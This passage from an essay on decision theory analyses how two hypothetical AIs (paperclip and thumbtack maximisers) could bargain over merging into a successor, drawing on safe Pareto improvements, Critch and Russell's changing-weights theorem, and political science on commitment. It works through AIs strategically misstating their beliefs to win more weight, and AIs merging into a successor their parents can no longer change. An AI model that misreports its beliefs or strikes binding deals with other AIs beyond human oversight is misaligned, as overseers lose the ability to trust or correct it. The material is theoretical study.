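Suppose P and T consider only successors that give paperclips at most 80% of the matter and thumbtacks at most 60%, and each demands its maximum. P could list a compromise that gives paperclips 60%. But if T would otherwise have accepted P's full demand, it now has a reason to leave that demand off its own list and hold out for the compromise. P can avoid this by listing only outcomes that give thumbtacks 20%, which is what T would get by accepting P's full demand. T then gains nothing by holding out. If T reasons the same way, it lists only outcomes that give paperclips 40%.

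The two lists overlap at an outcome where paperclips get 40% of the matter, thumbtacks get 20% and the other 40% is wasted. This still gives P a utility of 0.63 and T 0.45, compared with 0.42 and 0.28 from a war that destroys half the matter. In general, the method guarantees each party at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome.

The parties may do better than this minimum, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this isn't guaranteed under the paper's assumptions. If both sides are confident enough that the other will back down, neither wants to list anything more generous, because each expects it would lose a better deal. Even repeated rounds of renegotiation may not get them past the minimum.

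The guarantee also gives P and T nothing in the usual version of their problem, where any split is possible. An all-thumbtack world is efficient and gives P zero, and an all-paperclip world does the same to T, so the guaranteed minimum is zero for both. The guarantee matters most when conflict could be worse than surrender. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of mutually assured destruction between parties who would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

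The result assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs perfectly and commit without influencing each other's commitments. They must also believe that offering the fallback won't make anyone else bargain harder. That belief seems reasonable if P withdraws the fallback from a T that raises its demands, since T would then have little to gain by raising them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, has since raised two objections. T might not examine P's program in such detail and might instead demand more from anyone willing to renegotiate. The published algorithm also offers the fallback even to parties who have become more aggressive, which encourages exploitation. The Center expects that making the offer conditional would fix the second problem, but it has not yet confirmed this formally.

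### Different ideas of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair offers also limits the loss from a disagreement without settling who is right. Someone who thinks an even split of $10 is fair would turn down an offer of $4 about 17% of the time. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a reputation for such refusals as one for rationality, not useful irrationality.

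*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an earlier version of the rule that doesn't rely on chance. It lets a party accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the first party considers fair. Suppose war destroys nothing, T thinks an even split is fair, and P thinks paperclips should get 60.9%. T can accept a deal that gives paperclips slightly less than 50%, and P can accept one that gives thumbtacks slightly less than 39.1%. They can therefore agree on a deal that does both, which leaves about 11% of the matter unused.

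P gets a utility of about 0.71 from this deal, no more than it would get from an even split, so it gains nothing by asking for more. T gets about 0.63. If T had instead refused P's demand 41% of the time and gone to war, P would still have expected 0.71, but T only 0.53. T therefore loses much less from the waste than it would from occasional war. No set of weights leads to this deal, because a successor that maximises a weighted sum never leaves useful matter unused. To get that result, the parents would have to destroy some of the matter first or forbid the successor to use it.

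### The bargain that remains

P and T would soon notice the unused 11%. P would want it for paperclips, raising the paperclip share to 60.9%, and T would want it for thumbtacks, restoring the even split. This is their original disagreement about fairness. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the parties could still negotiate over such improvements, and that one might blackmail the other while they did. But if these talks fail and the first deal still holds, they lose a ninth of the matter instead of going to war.

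Simulated conflict has the same problem. Macé and colleagues describe two parties who both want to replace a war with a lottery, but one insists on the war's odds and the other on different odds, such as a coin toss. If a real war would destroy half the matter, P and T would both prefer to the war any lottery that gave P a 42% to 72% chance of winning. If P accepts only the war's odds of 60% and T accepts only a coin toss, they fight the real war. The war's odds are an obvious choice because they leave each side's chance of winning unchanged, but T could still hold out for the coin toss.

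Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The guaranteed minimum partly solves it, because the parties' lists only have to overlap. The parties also need a rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the rule doesn't start another conflict, because a party that dislikes the rule can get the same result by changing its list. The parties only need to use the same rule, much as they need to use the same programming language.

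The bargain over weights also remains, but it is smaller. If a real war would destroy half the matter, agreeing to simulate it narrows the disputed range of paperclip shares from 18–92% to 36–84%. Both sides still have a reason to settle on weights within that range, because they dislike gambling on the simulation's outcome.

Earlier commitments can make these gains impossible. If P has built a machine that blocks any successor unless paperclips get 80%, the machine will also block a successor that settles the matter by simulated war, unless P included an exception. Human developers could make a similar mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

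## Does settling the weights once settle them for good?

Suppose P and T agree on a pair of weights. Under Harsanyi's theorem, their successor would keep those weights whatever it later learned, but the theorem assumes that P and T agree about the probabilities. If they don't, both will prefer weights that change with the evidence.

### A bet inside the merger

Suppose the successor will soon find out whether a distant star is red or blue. The colour doesn't affect the supply of paperclips or thumbtacks, or who would win a war. P is 80% sure that the star is red and T is 80% sure that it is blue. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither wants to change its mind.

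With equal weights, the successor divides the matter evenly in either case, and each AI gets a utility of 0.707. Suppose the successor instead raises P's utility by 0.01 and lowers T's by about the same amount if the star is red, and does the reverse if it is blue. P sees an 80% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 20% chance of losing it, so it expects to gain 0.006. T makes the same calculation with the colours swapped and also expects to gain 0.006. So by their own beliefs, the even split wasn't efficient.

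To find out how far the adjustment should go, write down what the successor should maximise before anyone has seen the star. P's expected utility is 0.8 times its utility if the star is red plus 0.2 times its utility if the star is blue. For T, the two probabilities trade places. Multiply both expected utilities by the starting weight of 0.5, add them up and sort the terms by colour:

- red: 0.4 × P's utility + 0.1 × T's utility;
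- blue: 0.1 × P's utility + 0.4 × T's utility.

The successor can choose a different split for each colour, so it maximises each line separately. The table shows the result, with the weights scaled to add to one.

| Colour of the star | Weight on P | Share of matter for paperclips | P's utility | T's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.97 |

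Before they see the star, P and T each expect 0.825 from this arrangement, compared with 0.707 from fixed weights.

Critch proves a general version for any sequence of observations, which Critch and Russell (2017) call the Pareto-optimal control theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, at every step, it maximises a certain weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Each party's weight is its starting weight times the probability that its beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far. The successor must also use P's beliefs to estimate what an action would do for P, and T's beliefs to estimate what it would do for T. If the parties share all their beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the successor behaves as if the weights were fixed.

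The effects of several observations multiply. If a second, unrelated star also turns out to be red, and each AI had the same beliefs about it as about the first, P's weight rises to 0.94 and paperclips get 99.6% of the matter. If one star is red and the other blue, the weights return to one half each.

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 27. No fixed weights can achieve this, because the robot would either halve the cake or give all of it to the same person whatever its colour. Even at weights that make the robot indifferent between halving the cake and giving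 it all to one person, the other person can't expect more than 20.

The weights change the way a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs do. Someone who began equally confident in P's and T's views of the world would be 80% confident in P's view after seeing a red star, and P's new weight is also 0.8. But evidence normally changes only what an agent believes, while here it also changes what the successor pursues. Critch describes a fiction that would make sense of this, in which either the world works as P thinks and P's goals are the right ones, or it works as T thinks and T's goals are. Critch acknowledges that people often consider it a mistake to mix facts and values like this, but suggests that something similar might be going on when a person feels they have answered a moral question by observing the world.

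### What the bet is worth

P and T each expect 0.825 from the bet, but they can't both be right. Whatever the colour, their utilities will add up to 1.21, compared with 1.41 under an even split. Someone who thought red and blue equally likely would expect the bet to give each AI only 0.61 and would advise both to refuse it. The theorem is therefore a good guide to what two parties with firm beliefs would sign, but it is much weaker as a reason for anyone else to recommend the bet.

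The bet also makes sense only if the AIs have finished learning from each other. If T suspects that P has already seen the star through a telescope, T should move towards P's view instead of betting against it. T might even give up some of its starting weight in exchange for P's data. Critch lists this kind of trade among the unsolved problems for a theory of negotiation.

Critch also leaves open how to keep the parties honest about their beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and the successor accepts each AI's stated beliefs. If T is honest, P does best by claiming to be only about 55% sure that the star is red. P gives up little in the red case, where it still gets most of the matter, and gains more in the blue case. Its expected utility rises from 0.825 to 0.850, while T's falls to 0.77. If both AIs lie, they reach an equilibrium in which each claims to be two thirds sure and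 has an expected utility of 0.805. The lies make the bet smaller, but both AIs keep most of the gain they expected from it.

The AIs still have to bargain over the starting weights. With the usual payoffs from war, both would accept any starting weight on P between 0.21 and 0.88, a much wider range than the 0.43 to 0.70 for a successor with fixed weights. Disagreeing about the star makes a deal easier to reach because P and T can bet on it, whereas disagreeing about who would win a war made a deal harder. But the bet also widens the range they have to bargain over. The Nash solution gives P a starting weight of about 0.60. Paperclips then get 97% of the matter if the star is red and 12% if it is blue.

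One parent will regret the bet whichever colour the star is. With equal starting weights, a red star leaves T with 0.24, when it could have expected 0.4 from war. A blue star leaves P with 0.24, when it could have expected 0.6. If P and T had signed a treaty instead of merging, the loser could go to war once it knew the colour. To prevent this, they would have to keep paperclips' share between 36% and 84% in both cases, which limits the size of the bet. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still honour the contract after settling the bets. A merger doesn't rely on the loser's goodwill, because the loser has nothing left to fight with. Merging therefore allows larger bets than a treaty, but the loser can never recover what it lost.

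### Deciding before the facts are in

Parties who agree on every probability can also gain by settling the weights early. In Oesterheld's cake machine example, the two agents could commit to equal weights on the first day, before they know the flavour.

Suppose they instead wait until the second day and learn that the flavour is vanilla, which agent 2 likes twice as much as agent 1 does. Oesterheld suggests that it might be more natural to give agent 1 twice as much weight as agent 2. With those weights, each agent sends cake to the other, because the machine sends 20% more cake when an agent gives it away.

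| When the agents choose the weights | Agent 1's utility if the flavour is vanilla | Agent 2's utility if the flavour is vanilla | Each agent's average over both flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no cooperation) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| On the second day | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| On the first day | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The second-day weights make both agents better off than no cooperation, but the first-day weights are better for both on average.

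Oesterheld concludes that information that would shift the weights could be harmful, and that it would be important to persuade others to commit before they learn it. Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much in a compromise between distant civilisations, because the universe is so large that nobody is likely to learn enough about it to shift them.

P and T might learn a great deal about their war, however. Optimists about merging imagine that the AIs would predict the war's outcome and build a successor to match. This works well if they predict a 60% chance that P wins. But if they can forecast the winner with certainty, the predicted winner has no reason to leave the loser any matter, because this war destroys nothing. Before they see the forecast, P therefore expects 0.6 and T expects 0.4, exactly what they would expect from fighting. They gain from peace only by avoiding a gamble,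 and waiting for the forecast is the same gamble. They would do better to merge before seeing the forecast. It would do less harm if war were destructive, since even a certain winner would then give something up to avoid fighting.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock used uncertainty to explain how people could agree unanimously on a constitution. A group that needs a rule for choosing its rules also seems to need a rule for choosing that one, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people who write a constitution are unsure how its voting rules will affect them later, so self-interest leads them to choose rules that take everyone's position into account. If they all agree, they don't need a further rule. These constitution-writers are actually uncertain about their future positions, whereas Harsanyi's impartial chooser only imagines not knowing who they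 will be.

The argument works for P and T if they choose a bargaining rule early enough. Suppose they know that one of them will have a 60% chance of winning a war, but each is equally likely to be the stronger one. If they agree to split the surplus over war, each gets either 64% or 36% of the matter and has an expected utility of 0.700. Under equal sacrifice, each gets about 58% or 42% and has an expected utility of 0.705. A promise to divide the matter evenly, regardless of strength, is worth 0.707. The differences are small, but both AIs rank the three options in the same order, with the even split first. Once they learn that P is stronger, P's ranking reverses.

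The argument is less convincing for the weights themselves. A citizen may be in the majority on one vote and in the minority on the next, so the same voting rule can help or hurt them. But P will want paperclips in every decision the successor makes, so it will always want a higher weight for itself, even though it may not know how much iron or brass the successor will find.

Agents who know which of them is stronger can still have a reason to settle early if their strength might change. Suppose P's chance of winning a war is 60% today, but next year it will be either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. If the AIs wait and then use the Nash solution, P will get 92% or 28% of the matter, and expected utility is 0.74 for P and 0.57 for T. If they merge today, P gets 61% of the matter, and expected utility is 0.78 for P and 0.63 for T. Both should therefore prefer to merge today, which still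 reflects P's current advantage and spares each AI the risk that its position will get worse. But if P knew that its chance would rise to 90%, it would wait, so T might worry that an offer to merge today means P has had bad news about its chances.

### A deal that nobody can reopen

Whether a merger is permanent may also affect how hard the parents bargain over its terms. Many scholars of international relations had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that this expectation helps states enforce an agreement, but argues that it also gives them a reason to bargain harder over the terms.

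In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. Each prefers a different deal, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Suppose one deal is worth 0.6 a year to the first state and 0.4 to the second, while the other deal reverses these payoffs. Each year without a deal costs both states 0.1. Fearon shows that if the states don't settle immediately, the expected delay is

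d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)),

where d is the difference between a state's better and worse deal, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no deal. In this case, the delay is 0.2 / r. States that discount the future by 10% a year can expect to wait two years, and states that discount it by 1% can expect to wait twenty. More patient states care more about getting the better deal for years to come, and they lose less by giving in tomorrow instead of today.

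Despite the longer delay, patient states lose no larger a share of what they could have had. While the contest lasts, each state is indifferent between holding out and giving in, so holding out is worth no more to it than accepting its worse deal. Unless one of them might give in at the start, each state's expected payoff is equivalent to 0.4 a year, whatever the discount rate. This is a fifth less than the 0.5 they could have expected from tossing a coin between the deals.

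Fearon notes that the same logic applies to agreements that last for a limited time. States have more reason to hold out over the rules of a lasting trade regime than over a brief joint effort to stabilise a currency. A merger between P and T is an extreme case because it never ends. If P accepts half the matter instead of 61%, it gives up 11 percentage points forever.

Fearon also points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they don't think they can enforce. Serious talks therefore tend to happen where enforcement looks possible, and there bargaining may look like the main obstacle to cooperation. Two AIs that could merge would be in this position, because their successor would enforce any deal they reached.

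But such AIs may not hold out as long as the model predicts. It allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that states can usually divide the stakes in many more ways. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, the parties can propose any split, and they agree immediately no matter how patient they are. Two AIs that can exchange offers quickly and know each other's payoffs seem closer to Rubinstein's model. Fearon's would fit them better if earlier commitments had left only two deals available.

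P and T could lower the stakes by building a successor that lets them renegotiate the weights every century. Some international regimes also schedule renegotiations. But this would bring back the repeated bargaining that a merger avoids, and each parent would have a reason to spend the century improving its position for the next round. Critch's changing weights avoid this problem because the parents decide in advance how each possible observation will affect the weights.

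The parents would still have to agree on the rule for setting the weights. Political scientists have found a similar problem in voting. Suppose P, T and a third AI that wants staples divide matter by majority vote. P and T could vote to take half each. The staple AI could then offer P 60% and keep 40%, and T could respond by offering the staple AI half. Every division can lose to another in this way. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes majority rule as almost always unstable unless something artificially restricts the voters' preferences.

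Legislatures can prevent such cycles with rules about who may propose what. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, objected that this only moves the instability to the choice of rules, which the same people make. Anyone who dislikes an outcome has a reason to change the rule that produced it. Riker therefore described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

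P and T can't form majorities against each other, but their disagreement over outcomes can carry over to the choice of rule in the same way. If both AIs know that splitting the surplus would give paperclips six percentage points more of the matter than equal sacrifice would, then when they argue about which rule is fairer, they are also arguing about those six points.

Kenneth Shepsle replied to Riker in 1986. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, a paper on party government in the US House of Representatives, Shepsle noted that Riker's argument assumes each rule leads with certainty to one policy. If a rule might lead to any of several policies, people who disagree about policies needn't disagree as much about rules. This is a good reply when the future is hard to predict, which is also when Buchanan and Tullock's argument works best. It helps P and T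 much less once they can calculate what each rule would give them.

In later work, Shepsle was less confident that rules last once people have agreed on them. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) discusses the US Senate, whose rules carry over from one Congress to the next. Ending debate on a change to those rules takes two thirds of the senators present, but Shepsle describes how a simple majority could get around this on the first day of a new Congress. The majority leader could claim that the Senate is a new body and must adopt its rules afresh. If the presiding officer agreed and a majority upheld the ruling, the Senate could then change its rules by majority vote. Shepsle argues that a self-governing group can't commit itself to keeping its rules, because "There is no bond to post, no hostage to give." The rules last only as long as nearly everyone finds it worthwhile to follow them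 when the others do.

If P and T kept control of their successor, they would have the same problem. After a red star left T with 6% of the matter, T would want to renegotiate the weights, and an earlier promise might not stop it. Critch and Russell note that the people who build a shared system usually go on existing alongside it, and they leave to future work the case where those people keep some control. P and T avoid the problem only if they hand over everything and keep no power to change the successor. The successor has no reason to abandon the agreed rule, because the changes in weight are part of a single plan that maximises the sum its parents chose at the start. Riker's problem can then arise only before the merger, while either parent can still refuse to sign.
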